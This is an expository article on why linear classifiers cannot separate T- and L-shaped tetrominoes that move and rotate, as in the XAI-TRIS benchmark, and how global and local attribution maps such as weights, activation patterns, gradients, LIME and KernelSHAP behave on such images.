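# Linear models, convolutional networks and the explanation of patterns that move and rotate

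## The task of classifying a shape whose position and angle vary

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of an image and returns a label, such as "dog" or "tumour". Machine learning produces such programs by adjusting the numbers inside a model until its labels match those of many example images. People can seldom tell from these numbers why the model gave an image a particular label, so researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) have built methods that score each pixel by its importance to the label. Classifying and explaining both become harder when the object can appear anywhere in the image and at any angle, as objects in photographs usually do.

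No fixed set of pixels identifies a T-shape that can move and rotate. For example, two small images might each contain a T of four bright squares on a noisy grey background. In one image the T stands upright near the top left corner, and in the other it lies on its side near the bottom right, so the two Ts have no pixels in common. Over many such images, every part of the picture belongs to a T at some time. If other images contain an L-shape that moves about in the same way, the same pixels belong to an L about as often. A T is defined by how its bright pixels are arranged relative to one another.

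LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in their review *Deep learning*, explain that a good classifier has to ignore an animal's position, pose and lighting but still respond to the slight differences between a white wolf and a Samoyed, a wolf-like white dog. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have few pixels in common, while a Samoyed and a wolf in the same position on similar backgrounds may look nearly identical. The T and the L present a simpler version of the same problem. Both consist of a bar of three squares with a fourth attached to its side, at the middle for the T and at one end for the L. Sliding the fourth square along the bar turns one letter into the other, and this changes far fewer pixels than moving the whole T across the image.

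### Models, maps and symmetries

The simplest model for such a task is a linear classifier. It gives each pixel one fixed weight, adds up the weighted pixels and compares the sum with a threshold. For an image with D pixels x₁ to x_D, the rule is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_D x_D > threshold.

The weights w are the same for every image, which is what defeats this model once the shapes move freely.

A fully connected network stacks several layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of all the pixels, or of all the outputs of the previous layer, and passes the result through a non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Units don't share weights, and each has a separate weight for every input. A convolutional network instead applies the same small filters at every position and combines their responses. Weiler's *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance*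 describes this operation as sliding a template across the image and matching it with the signal at each position.

Two words describe how a model's output behaves when its input shifts or turns. Let g stand for a shift or a rotation, and g·x for the image x after it. A function f is invariant if its output stays the same:

f(g·x) = f(x).

It is equivariant if its output shifts or turns along with the input:

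f(g·x) = g·f(x).

The introductory essay *Equivariant neural networks* illustrates invariance and equivariance with two everyday tasks. Naming the object in an image requires invariance, while marking the object's pixels requires equivariance, because the marked region has to follow the object. The textbook chapter *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* treats shifts and rotations as symmetries of the classification problem, meaning changes to the input that don't change the correct label. Strictly, g acts on the whole image, including the background, whereas only the shape moves in the T and L images. This slight difference matters when determining what a given network guarantees.

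An attribution map gives each pixel of an image a score for its importance to a prediction. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguishes local methods, which explain individual predictions, from global methods, which focus on whole datasets. For images, a local explanation is a map for a single image, and a global explanation is one map for the whole model, such as the weights of a linear classifier laid out as a picture.

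The label should be invariant, meaning that a T is still labelled T when it moves. But a map that highlights the T should be equivariant, meaning that when the T moves to the bottom right, the high scores move there too. A single global map cannot do this because it is the same for every image.

### The XAI-TRIS images

Testing whether an attribution map highlights the right pixels requires knowing which pixels are right. This is rarely known for photographs. A dog classifier may rely on the ears, the fur or the lawn behind the dog, and nobody can say beforehand which of these should count. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2024) avoided this problem in *XAI-TRIS* by generating the images themselves. Their benchmark asks a model to classify images by the tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris, that they contain. It has four tasks, each with three kinds of background. The RIGID task matters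 most here. It is named after rigid-body motion because the shape moves and rotates but keeps its size and form.

Each RIGID dataset contains 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 pixels per image, with a single brightness value per pixel. Each image contains a T or an L, chosen at random with equal probability. The shape is made of blocks 4 pixels wide and fits in a rectangle of 12 by 8 pixels. It is randomly shifted and rotated by a random multiple of 90 degrees, but always stays entirely inside the image. Clark and colleagues chose the T and the L because each looks different in all four orientations.

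A placement is one combination of position and rotation. If shapes shift in steps of one pixel, a 12-by-8 figure has 53 × 57 = 3,021 positions in each orientation, or about 12,000 placements for each shape. With 90 percent of the images used for training, a model trains on about 18,000 examples of a T, an average of one or two per placement, each in different noise. Blocks 8 pixels wide, the size in the benchmark's other tasks, would allow only about 8,000 placements. Clark and colleagues say they used smaller blocks to get a larger set of placements.

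The following formula produces each image x:

x = α · R(H(a)) + (1 − α) · G(η).

Here a is an image with ones at the tetromino's pixels and zeros elsewhere. The filter H blurs it slightly, with a spread of 1.5 pixels, so that the edges blend into the background. R is a random shift and rotation, drawn separately for each image. η is the background, and G is any smoothing applied to it. Before mixing, Clark and colleagues divide all the shape images by the square root of the sum of their squared pixel values across the dataset, and they do the same for the backgrounds. The signal weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. At α = 0.5 shapes and backgrounds contribute equal total energy, and at lower values the backgrounds contribute more. Finally, they scale all pixel values to lie between −1 and 1.

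The three backgrounds differ in how their pixels relate to one another:

- White noise gives every pixel an independent random value from a normal distribution.
- Smoothed noise is white noise after a strong blur with a spread of 10 pixels, which leaves soft clouds of light and dark in which neighbouring pixels have similar values.
- The photographs come from ImageNet, a large public collection, and Clark and colleagues crop them to size, turn them grey and centre their brightness on zero.

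The noise is smoothed to create suppressor variables, which are features unrelated to the class that a model uses to cancel noise in features that are related to it. A background pixel just outside the T carries no information about the class, but it resembles the background hidden underneath the T, so a model can use it to estimate that background and subtract it. White noise creates no suppressor variables because each background pixel is unrelated to its neighbours.

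Because the benchmark's own program places every shape, the correct pixels are known for each image. The ground-truth mask is the set of pixels where the blurred and moved shape, R(H(a)), is not zero. The blur would in principle spread a faint trace of the shape over the entire image, so Clark and colleagues set values below 5 percent of the maximum to zero. The resulting mask is slightly larger than the tetromino. In the RIGID task, the mask differs for nearly every image, so an average over thousands of local maps would have no fixed pattern to match. For this reason, they computed no global maps for the task.

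Later studies have kept this construction. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *EXACT*, included the images in a prototype platform that scores explanation methods submitted by their developers. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) generated its data in the same way. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, used a reduced version, 8 by 8 pixels, to test whether removing the correlations between pixels improves attribution maps.

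### The same shapes in fixed positions

XAI-TRIS also contains a version of the task, named LIN for linear, in which the shapes do not move or rotate. The T is always upright near the top left corner and the L is always near the bottom right, with blocks 8 pixels wide. The mixing formula is the same, except that R leaves the shape where it is.

A linear classifier is well suited to the task when the shapes are in known places. Positive weights on the pixels of the L and negative weights on those of the T give a sum that is high for one class and low for the other. In white noise, with α = 0.03, Clark and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 89.7 percent for their linear model on test images. Most of the errors are due to the noise. The two classes are about √2 · 64 · α/(1 − α) ≈ 2.8 noise standard deviations apart, so even the best possible classifier would be right only about 92 percent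 of the time. Against the photographs, at α = 0.1, the linear model reached 87.5 percent. In smoothed noise it reached 100 percent with an even weaker signal, α = 0.02, perhaps because the correlated background pixels allowed it to cancel most of the noise.

The fixed task is also easier than it looks because position alone reveals the class. A model can succeed by comparing the brightness of two regions, and the shapes of the T and the L hardly matter. The mask for every image covers both regions, because a missing T at the top left is as informative as an L at the bottom right. Most photographs have no common frame like this, but some real data nearly do. Brain researchers, for example, often rotate and stretch scans into a common position so that they can compare them point by point, which gives a fixed weight for each point a clear meaning.

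The two tasks use very different signal weights (α), which matters when comparing their scores. Clark and colleagues tried 20 values of α for each task and looked for the point at which the trained models averaged at least 80 percent accuracy. For the RIGID task they chose 0.575 in white noise, 0.375 in smoothed noise and 0.6 with photographs. Ignoring the blur, a shape that fills n of the 4,096 pixels stands out from white noise by roughly (α/(1 − α)) · √(4096/n) standard deviations at each of its pixels. That is about one eighth of a standard deviation in the fixed task, too faint to see in a single image, and more than ten in the RIGID task, where the shape is plainly visible. Faintness therefore does not explain any trouble a model has with the moving shapes in white noise.

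### Classifying, locating and explaining

Accuracy on new images shows whether a model can classify the shapes, and measuring it doesn't require an attribution map. Whether an explanation can locate the shape is a separate question. The test is to overlay the attribution map on the ground-truth mask and measure how much of the importance falls inside the mask, which can be scored in several ways.

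An explanation can agree with the mask without showing what the model uses, because a map can highlight a shape simply because the shape is conspicuous. A plain edge filter, for example, will trace the outline of a bright T without using the model. Clark and colleagues included such filters in their comparison as a baseline that attribution methods should beat.

A map can also describe the network faithfully without matching the mask. A network might tell T from L using only the junction where the fourth square meets the bar. A faithful map would then mark only a few pixels of the mask, and Clark and colleagues accept that such a map is just as correct as one that covers the whole shape. They are stricter about suppressor variables. A model working in smoothed noise may depend on background pixels beside the T, and a map that highlights them would describe the model accurately. Clark and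 colleagues would still call that map wrong, because they count a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the class, or if the construction of the data gives it one. Someone who wants to learn about the shapes has good reason to adopt that definition, but someone debugging the network may need the map to show those background pixels.

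## Why a linear classifier cannot separate two shifted shapes

A linear classifier computes an image's score as a weighted sum of its pixels, written w·x. Good weights are easy to find when the T and the L stay in fixed places. When the shapes can appear anywhere, no choice of weights separates them, however many training images are available. This is because a shape's average score over all positions depends only on its total brightness, and the T and the L are equally bright, so their average scores are the same. Researchers have known this since the 1960s, when they studied the perceptron, an early learning machine whose trainable part is a linear classifier.

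### Adding up the scores over all positions

Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky sketch a short proof in their lecture course *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*. It uses two patterns with the same number of "on" pixels, which have the value 1, while all other pixels are 0. The patterns shift with wrap-around, so pixels that leave one side of the image re-enter on the opposite side.

Take a T and an L made of four single pixels each. Place the T once at each of the D positions in the image and add up the D scores. Each of its four squares visits every pixel exactly once, so every weight enters the total four times:

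total for T = 4 · (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_D).

The L also has four squares, so its total is the same. But to separate the shapes, a classifier would have to score every T above the threshold and every L at or below it, which would make the total for T larger. Since the totals are equal, no such weights exist.

The result holds with or without rotation, because including all four orientations multiplies both totals by four and leaves them equal. Noise doesn't help the classifier as long as the background is unrelated to the class, because it then adds the same amount to the average score of each shape. Stacking several linear layers doesn't help either, as Hinton and colleagues point out, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum.

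### The group invariance theorem

Minsky and Papert (1967) proved a more general result in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*. They classify properties of black-and-white figures by how many pixels must be considered together. A property has order k if k is the smallest number for which a weighted sum of yes-or-no tests, each depending on at most k pixels, can decide the property by comparison with a threshold. A linear classifier weighs each pixel separately, so it can decide only properties of order 1 (or trivial ones that never vary).

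The theorem concerns groups of transformations. A group contains the combination of any two of its members and a reverse for each of them, as wrap-around shifts do. Suppose that:

- G is a finite group of rearrangements of the pixels;
- moving any of the tests by a member of G gives another of the tests;
- some weighted sum of the tests decides a property that no member of G changes.

Then some weighted sum decides the property and also gives equal weights to any two tests that G can carry into each other.

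When the threshold is zero, a figure that has the property gives a positive sum, and so does every transformed copy, because the copies have the property too. The proof again adds these sums over the whole group, which gives a positive total. Moving the figure has the same effect as moving the tests the opposite way, so this total equals a single weighted sum for the original figure, in which each test's weight is the total of the old weights of all its moved versions. Tests that G can carry into each other therefore have the same weight. The same argument applies to figures without the property, with the sign reversed.

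Minsky and Papert's third corollary applies this result to single pixels. Wrap-around shifts form a transitive group, meaning that they can move any pixel to any other. The pixel weights can therefore all be equal, so the weighted sum counts the "on" pixels. The only order-1 properties unchanged by these shifts are "the area is greater than m" and "the area is less than m". The T and the L both have an area of four blocks, so neither property can separate them.

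The corollary assumes more than the classification task requires. It covers properties that stay the same when any possible figure is transformed, but a T-or-L classifier could treat a U-shape differently in different places and still classify every T and L correctly. The corollary also assumes black-and-white pixels. Farrell, Bordelon and colleagues (2021) needed neither assumption in *Capacity of Group-Invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations*. They proved in Lemma 1 that a linear classifier can separate a collection of orbits exactly when it can separate the averages of those orbits, where an image's orbit is the set of all its transformed copies.

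The proof takes a few lines. Let y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and put the threshold at zero. If weights w separate the orbits, then y(w·gx) is positive for every transformation g of every image x. An average of positive numbers is positive, so y(w·x̄) is positive too, where x̄ is the average of the orbit. Hence w separates the averages. Conversely, suppose that w separates the averages, and let w̄ be the average of w over the group. Then

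w̄ · gx = w · x̄ for every g,

because transforming an image first and then averaging over all transformations gives the same average as before. Thus w̄ gives every copy of x the score that w gives the average, and it separates the orbits. A threshold other than zero changes nothing essential, as Farrell and colleagues note, since it acts like an extra input that always has the value 1.

Under wrap-around shifts, the average of an orbit is a uniform grey image with the mean brightness of the original. A linear classifier that must give every shift of an image the same label can use only this brightness. The T and the L have the same average image, so a linear classifier cannot tell them apart. Ten images with ten different brightnesses can be divided into two labelled classes in 1,024 ways. By Farrell and colleagues' formula, a linear classifier can achieve 20 of these for all shifts at once,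 which are the divisions that put every image above some brightness in one class and the rest in the other. In a convolutional network, the capacity grows with the number of filters.

A rule that looks at two pixels at a time can, however, separate the two shapes. Minsky and Papert show that an order-2 rule that ignores position can use only the number of pairs of "on" pixels at each distance and direction. The fourth square of the T has two diagonal neighbours, the fourth square of the L has one, and no other squares in either shape are diagonal neighbours. The number of diagonal pairs is therefore 2 for a T and 1 for an L in every position and orientation. Each pair contributes the product of two pixel values, which a weighted sum of single pixels cannot reproduce.

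### Why training ends at chance

A classifier that cannot be perfect might still be right 90 percent of the time. For shapes that wrap around, though, the usual way of training a linear classifier yields no better than a coin toss. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where b plays the role of the threshold. Training looks for the w and b with the lowest average loss:

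loss(w, b) = E[log(1 + e^−y(w·x + b))].

Here E denotes the average over all images, and y is +1 for a T and −1 for an L. This loss is convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl, so any point where its slope is zero is a lowest point. When the classes are equally frequent, its slope with respect to the weights at w = 0 and b = 0 is

−½ E[yx] = −¼ (μ_T − μ_L),

where μ_T and μ_L are the average images of the two classes. With wrap-around these are the same uniform grey, plus the same average background, so the slope is zero. The slope with respect to b is zero as well because the classes are balanced. The best model has no weight on any pixel and gives every image a probability of one half.

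The same holds for other convex losses. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing information about a chosen concept from a model's internal representations, proves this in general. The average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score, and a linear model's average score for a class is its score for the class's average image. If the classes share one average image, every linear model therefore does no better than some constant model, which ignores its input. The paper also proves the converse for the logistic loss. If the class averages differ, some linear model does better than every constant one.

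*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) extends the first result to polynomials. A polynomial of degree N in the pixels cannot beat a constant if the classes have the same averages for all products of up to N pixels. T and L images have the same averages for single pixels but not for products of two pixels, because the two shapes have different numbers of diagonal neighbours.

A linear rule can still be right slightly more than half the time. The argument above does not rule this out, because accuracy counts mistakes and is not a convex function of the weights. In an 8 by 8 wrap-around image without noise, each shape has 64 × 4 = 256 placements. Suppose a rule gives a weight of 1 to the four pixels of one 2 by 2 patch and 0 to all others, and answers T when the score is at least 3. The T fills three pixels of the patch in 8 placements and the L in only 4, because a T contains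 two three-pixel bends and an L contains one. The rule is right in (8 + 252)/512 = 50.8 percent of cases, even though the average score is 0.25 for both shapes. Using four such patches, spaced two pixels apart, raises this to 53.1 percent.

Logistic regression would not find these rules because they do not lower its loss. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, show how inaccurate the rule with the lowest loss can be. In a numerical version of their example, each data point is a single number, and 98 percent of the points lie 0.01 from zero, with positives on the right and negatives on the left. The other 2 percent lie 1 from zero, with the labels swapped. Calling everything on the right positive and everything on the left negative is correct for 98 percent of the points. Minimising the logistic loss produces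 the opposite rule, which is correct for only 2 percent, because the few distant points influence the loss more than the many near ones.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for the numerical summaries of medical images that hospitals share. When two groups have equal means, some linear scores may still rank a member of one group above a member of the other more than half the time, but a fully fitted logistic model gives everyone the same score. They add that this guarantee holds only for the data whose means are equal. In a finite set of training images, the averages for T and L differ slightly by accident, so the fitted weights won't be exactly zero. These weights may improve accuracy on the training images, but new images won't have the same accidental differences.

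### Images with borders

The RIGID images do not wrap around, so a shape stops at the border. In the honours thesis *Extension of the Group Invariance Theorem for Perceptrons*, Gordon points out that the allowed moves then do not form a group, because a shape can move right only until it reaches the edge. Gordon extends the theorem to such restricted moves, provided that the pixels a rule depends on stay inside the image when moved. A classifier that reads border pixels does not meet this condition, so the extension does not rule out a cue at the border.

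An 8 by 8 image with blocks of one pixel shows that there is one. Each shape fits in a box of 3 by 2 pixels, which has 6 × 7 = 42 positions in each of four orientations, or 168 placements. The table lists how many of these placements cover a given pixel.

| Location of the pixel | Number of pixels | Placements of T | Placements of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central 4 by 4 square | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| One step from the border, at a corner of that ring | 4 | 12 | 10 |
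| One step from the border, elsewhere | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| On the border, at a corner | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| On the border, next to a corner | 8 | 5 | 5 or 6 |
| On the border, elsewhere | 16 | 6 | 7 |

Each shape has 16 placements that cover a given pixel in the centre of the image, because any of its four squares can land there in any of the four orientations. A pixel at a corner of the image can only be covered by a square at a corner of the shape's bounding box. The L fills three corners of its box and the T fills two. On average, an L has exactly one square on the image border and a T has 0.86.

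The class averages therefore differ slightly, and a linear model can exploit the difference. For example, a rule could count the shape's squares on the border and classify the shape as an L when there are at least two. Without noise, this rule correctly classifies 136 of the 168 Ts and 52 of the 168 Ls, or 56 percent overall. In larger images, a smaller share of placements touches the border. On a 16 by 16 grid, which has the proportions of the RIGID images, the same rule is right 53 percent of the time.

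Better weights could improve on this rule, but they could never make it perfect. Four Ts fill a square of 4 by 4 blocks exactly, and so do four Ls:

```
Four Ts      Four Ls

a a a b      a a a b
c a b b      a b b b
c c d b      c c c d
c d d d      c d d d
```

The scores of the four Ts add up to the sum of the weights in the square, and so do the scores of the four Ls. Because the totals are equal, any threshold leaves at least one of these eight placements on the wrong side. This is Hinton and colleagues' argument without the wrap-around, and it holds wherever such a square fits in the image.

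### Cases in which a linear model works

The argument depends on equal brightness and free movement, and linear models can succeed when either is missing. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) prove in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that a linear classifier can separate all wrap-around shifts of two sets of images exactly when every image in one set has a greater total brightness than every image in the other. The best weights are then equal for all pixels.

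Such a classifier can be fragile. In one of Singla and colleagues' examples, one class is a white dot on grey and the other is a black dot on grey. If the dots stay in a fixed place, the images in the two classes are a distance of 2 apart. If the dots can appear anywhere, a linear classifier can separate the classes by a gap of at most 2/√d, where d is the number of pixels. For a 64 by 64 image, that is about 0.03, so a barely visible change in overall brightness can reverse the classifier's answer.

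Brightness would still be a strong cue in the RIGID images if the shapes differed in size. If the L had a fifth block of the same brightness, the total brightness of the two classes in white noise at α = 0.575 would differ by about 2.7 standard deviations, ignoring the blur. A linear classifier could then be right about 91 percent of the time without using the arrangement of the blocks.

*Diffeomorphic Learning* (2018) includes a test with rows of 100 pixels that contain a bright segment of 10 or 11 pixels at a random position, with wrap-around. Summing the pixels would separate the two lengths perfectly if every bright pixel had the value 1, but each has a random value between 0.75 and 1.25. Logistic regression trained on 100 examples of each length had an error rate of 46 percent. The paper attributes this poor performance to the random values. However, the sums for the two lengths still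 differ by about two standard deviations, so a rule that simply added up the pixels would be wrong only about 14 percent of the time. Much of the error probably comes from having to estimate 100 weights from 200 examples.

A linear model can also work when the shapes move only slightly. If each shape in XAI-TRIS's fixed task could shift by up to 2 pixels in any direction, the central 4 by 4 pixels of each 8-pixel-wide block would be bright in every image of that shape. The two average images would blur at the edges but remain clearly different, and weights on those central pixels would still separate the shapes. These weights fail once the shifts are so large that both shapes cover the same pixels about equally often.

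A linear rule can still separate the two shapes under large shifts if the shifts go in only one direction. Suppose both shapes have their bar in one known row and the fourth square in the row below, under the middle of the bar for the T and under its left end for the L. The shapes slide sideways without wrap-around. The rule gives each pixel in the lower row a weight equal to its column number, and each pixel in the upper row a weight of minus one third of its column number. The score is then the position of the fourth square minus the position of the bar's centre, which is 0 for every T and −1 for every L. Minsky and Papert mention this possibility in a note. Without the requirement of invariance, order-1 rules can compute moments, which are sums weighted by distance from a chosen point or axis. Wrap-around breaks the rule because the column numbers jump at the edge. If the shapes can also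 rotate and move up and down, no linear rule is always right, as the 4 by 4 squares above show.

### Logistic regression on the RIGID images

The experiments agree with the theory. Clark and colleagues trained logistic regression on the RIGID images over a range of signal strengths, with ten training runs per setting, and it did not perform above chance at any strength. The result was the same on a smaller version of the benchmark with 8 by 8 images and ten signal strengths. Logistic regression had done well on the fixed shapes.

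Increasing the signal strength makes the shapes easier to see but leaves the class averages identical, so the linear model fails even when the T or the L stands out plainly from the noise. Fully connected and convolutional networks exceeded 80 percent accuracy on the same images, so the images did contain the information needed to tell the shapes apart.

"Chance" may be slightly above 50 percent here, because the border cue should in principle give a linear model a small advantage, especially in the 8 by 8 images. Clark and colleagues plot average accuracies, and a gain of a percentage point or two would be hard to see in the plots. Their test set for the larger images contains 2,000 images, enough to measure a single model's accuracy to within about two percentage points. For the larger images, the model also has to estimate 4,096 weights from 36,000 noisy examples, so it may fail to learn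 such a weak cue. It learns mostly accidental differences between the training images, so a map of its weights can show little else.

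## What linear explanations show when the pattern moves

Researchers also use linear explanations for networks that do solve the RIGID task. Some of these explanations can follow a moving shape and others cannot, because the term covers four kinds of map:

- the weights of a linear model, laid out as a picture;
- the model's activation pattern, which is the covariance of each pixel with the model's output;
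- the average of the maps for many single images;
- the weights of a linear function that approximates a network around one image.

Weights, activation patterns and averages are global maps, while an approximation around one image is a local map.

### Weights and activation patterns

A large weight does not prove that a pixel contains information about the class. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, demonstrate this with two measurement channels, such as two electrodes on the scalp. One channel records a brain signal s mixed with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. The other records only the disturbance:

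x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The difference x₁ − x₂ equals s, so the best weights are (1, −1). If we use the size of each weight as an importance score, the two channels get equal scores, although x₂ does not contain s.

The channel x₂ is a suppressor variable because it helps the prediction only by cancelling the disturbance in x₁. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. Suppose a biological marker indicates a disease that men and women get equally often, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A model can diagnose more accurately if it subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A doctor who sees that sex influences the model might wrongly conclude that it also influences the disease.

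A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the averages of two classes differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The class label has a correlation of 0.83 with the first channel and 0.04 with the second. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 with weights proportional to (1, 2), so the channel without class information has twice the weight of the other.

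The activation pattern measures how strongly the model's output is present in each channel. Let ŝ = w·x be the output, and assume for simplicity that all variables have an average of zero. Haufe and colleagues split the data into a part that is proportional to the output and a remainder ε that is uncorrelated with it:

x = aŝ + ε.

Multiplying both sides by ŝ and averaging over the data eliminates ε, which leaves

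a = Cov[x, ŝ] / Var[ŝ] = Σₓw / Var[ŝ].

Here Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the data, a table of how each pair of channels varies together. In the heartbeat example, the output is s. If s and d are unrelated, the covariance of s with x₁ is Var[s] and its covariance with x₂ is zero, so the activation pattern is (1, 0). In the example with weights (1, 2), the pattern is again proportional to (1, 0).

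Haufe and colleagues also simulated 64 channels in an 8 by 8 grid, with a signal in two corners and a disturbance that overlapped it in one of them. Over 100 datasets, the weights of ordinary logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.44 with the true map of the signal. Penalties that keep weights small or set many of them to zero raised this to 0.76 and 0.65, respectively, but the weights still marked a corner that contained only the disturbance. The activation patterns of all these models had an average correlation of at least 0.96 with the true map.

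The weights and the activation pattern are the same, up to a constant factor, if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance. These conditions nearly hold for XAI-TRIS's fixed task in white noise, where the shapes are very faint. In smoothed noise, the two can look quite different.

### Global maps of a moving shape

Activation patterns handle suppressors, but they don't help when the shape moves. The weights of a linear function that is invariant to wrap-around shifts don't help either, because they are equal at every pixel and their map is a uniform grey square.

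The activation pattern fares no better. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical way to build a linear classifier, uses the weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ_T − μ_L),

where μ_T and μ_L are the average images of the two classes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the pixels within a class. Multiplying these weights by Σ gives μ_T − μ_L, the difference between the average images. (Using the covariance matrix of both classes together only rescales the result.) With wrap-around the average images are identical, so this difference is zero at every pixel.

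In images with borders, the average T and the average L differ only near the edge. A RIGID shape is at most 12 pixels long, so if we ignore the blur, a pixel at least 11 pixels from every edge belongs to a T in as many placements as to an L. The activation pattern is therefore zero in the central 42 by 42 pixels. Along the sides, the average L is slightly brighter in the outermost five rows of pixels, and the average T is slightly brighter a few rows further in. These differences are at most about 0.1 percent of the shape's brightness. In white noise, chance differences between two averages of 18,000 images are about 0.2 percent, so the differences near the edge would be hard to see.

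A linear model trained on RIGID images still has some nonzero weights, so one can compute an activation pattern from them. The pattern correctly describes how the model's output varies with each pixel, but that output has almost nothing to do with the class. Haufe and colleagues warn about this problem and recommend using a model's accuracy on new data to decide whether to interpret its activation pattern, which rules out interpreting the pattern of a linear model that performs at chance.

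Averaging the maps of a better model doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a perfect method gives a score of 1 to the pixels of the shape in each image and 0 to all others. A T or an L covers a given central pixel in 256 of its roughly 12,000 placements, so the average score there is about 0.02 for either shape. The average map is a grey square that fades towards the edges, even though every individual map is correct. Clark and colleagues computed such averages only for their other tasks, because this task has no fixed mask.

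Undoing each image's shift and rotation before averaging would help by lining up the maps. This is possible with generated images because the program sets each placement. In ordinary photographs, someone would first have to find the object and determine its angle, which is much of what the map was supposed to show.

Moving shapes also complicate the definition of a suppressor. Wilming and colleagues use a stricter form of the XAI-TRIS definition of importance, under which a pixel is important only if it is statistically associated with the class across the whole dataset. Away from the borders of a RIGID image, and again ignoring the blur, each pixel has the same distribution of brightness in T images as in L images. None of the central pixels is therefore important by this definition, not even those that a T covers in the image being explained, so a useful map of a RIGID image has to be local.

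### Why a local map can follow the shape

The simplest local map is the gradient. For a network with output f(x), the gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the output changes as each pixel of x becomes brighter. It contains the weights of the linear function that best matches f for very small changes to the image:

f(x + u) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·u.

These weights can differ from image to image. If f is invariant, they move along with the image. To see why, let g be a wrap-around shift or a quarter turn, which rearranges the pixels and carries pixel i to position g(i). Let eᵢ be an image that is 1 at pixel i and 0 elsewhere, and let t be a small number. Then

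f(gx + t·e_g(i)) = f(g(x + t·eᵢ)) = f(x + t·eᵢ).

The first step holds because brightening pixel i and then moving the image has the same effect as moving the image and then brightening pixel g(i). The second step is the invariance of f. Subtracting f(gx) = f(x), dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero shows that the slope at pixel g(i) of the moved image equals the slope at pixel i of the original. For all pixels at once,

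∇f(gx) = g·∇f(x).

An invariant function therefore has an equivariant gradient, wherever the gradient exists. This also explains why linear models fail. A linear function has the same gradient, w, for every image, so equivariance requires w = g·w, and only a uniform map satisfies this for all shifts. A non-linear function is not restricted in this way because its gradient can depend on the image.

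The number of diagonal pairs, 2 for a T and 1 for an L, gives a small example. If f(x) computes it as a sum of products of pixel values, the slope of f at a pixel is the sum of that pixel's four diagonal neighbours. Around a T on a black background, the gradient looks like this:

```
Image          Gradient

. . . . .      1 1 2 1 1
. # # # .      0 1 0 1 0
. . # . .      1 1 2 1 1
. . . . .      0 1 0 1 0
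```

If the T moves or turns, these numbers move and turn with it. They add up to 16, but those on the T add up to only 4. The rest are on dark pixels around it, where a bright pixel would create new diagonal pairs. The gradient describes the function correctly but outlines the shape poorly. Multiplying each slope by the brightness of its pixel, as some attribution methods do, would remove everything outside the T in this noiseless image. It would also give the middle square of the bar a score of zero, because that square belongs to no diagonal pair.

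Equivariance thus guarantees that a map moves consistently, but not that it lands on the shape. Even this guarantee holds only under certain conditions. Each RIGID image has a new background, so two maps of the same T can differ because of the noise. Turning an image by 30 degrees requires blending neighbouring pixels, so the simple equation no longer holds exactly. A trained network may also be only approximately invariant. Its outputs for two placements can then be nearly equal while its gradients differ a lot, because a fine ripple in a function can greatly change its slope while barely changing its value.

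### LIME and KernelSHAP

A gradient describes only tiny changes to an image. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a linear function to larger ones. It needs only the network's outputs, so it works with any model. For an image, the usual procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the image into D′ patches.
2. Make many altered copies, and in each one replace a random selection of patches with a reference value such as grey. Record each copy as a list z′, with 1 for each patch kept and 0 for each patch replaced.
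3. Run the network on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight Π(z′) = exp(−k²/σ²), where k is the number of replaced patches and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Find the linear function of z′ that best matches the network's outputs, counting each copy according to its weight.

The fifth step looks for the coefficients v that minimise

E[Π(z′) · (f(z) − v·z′)²] + λ‖v‖²,

where z is the altered image that belongs to z′, and the last term discourages large coefficients. The coefficient of each patch is its importance.

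KernelSHAP fits the same kind of function without the penalty and with different weights. A copy that keeps m of the D′ patches has the weight

Π(z′) = (D′ − 1) / [C(D′, m) · m · (D′ − m)],

where C(D′, m) is the number of ways to choose m patches from D′. With four patches, a copy that keeps one or three of them has a weight of 1/4, and a copy that keeps two has a weight of 1/8. The formula gives infinite weight to the copies that keep all patches or none, so the fit has to match these exactly. With these weights, the coefficients are Shapley values, a notion from game theory. The Shapley value of a patch is the average change in the output when the patch is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the patches.

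Both methods can follow a moving shape. Suppose each pixel is its own patch and the reference value is the same everywhere. Moving the image then moves its altered copies in the same way. An invariant network gives the moved copies the same outputs as the unmoved ones, so the fitted coefficients move too, apart from random differences in which copies the method draws. With larger patches on a fixed grid, this holds only for moves that carry the grid onto itself. If the patches are 8 pixels wide, shifting the T by 8 pixels shifts the map, but shifting it by 3 pixels changes how the grid divides the T and may change the scores.

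Neither LIME nor KernelSHAP removes suppressors, because both approximate what the model computes. For the function x₁ − x₂ with a reference value of zero, KernelSHAP and LIME without its penalty both give the scores x₁ and −x₂. They therefore score the suppressor x₂ as important in every example where the disturbance is present.

### Activation patterns inside a network

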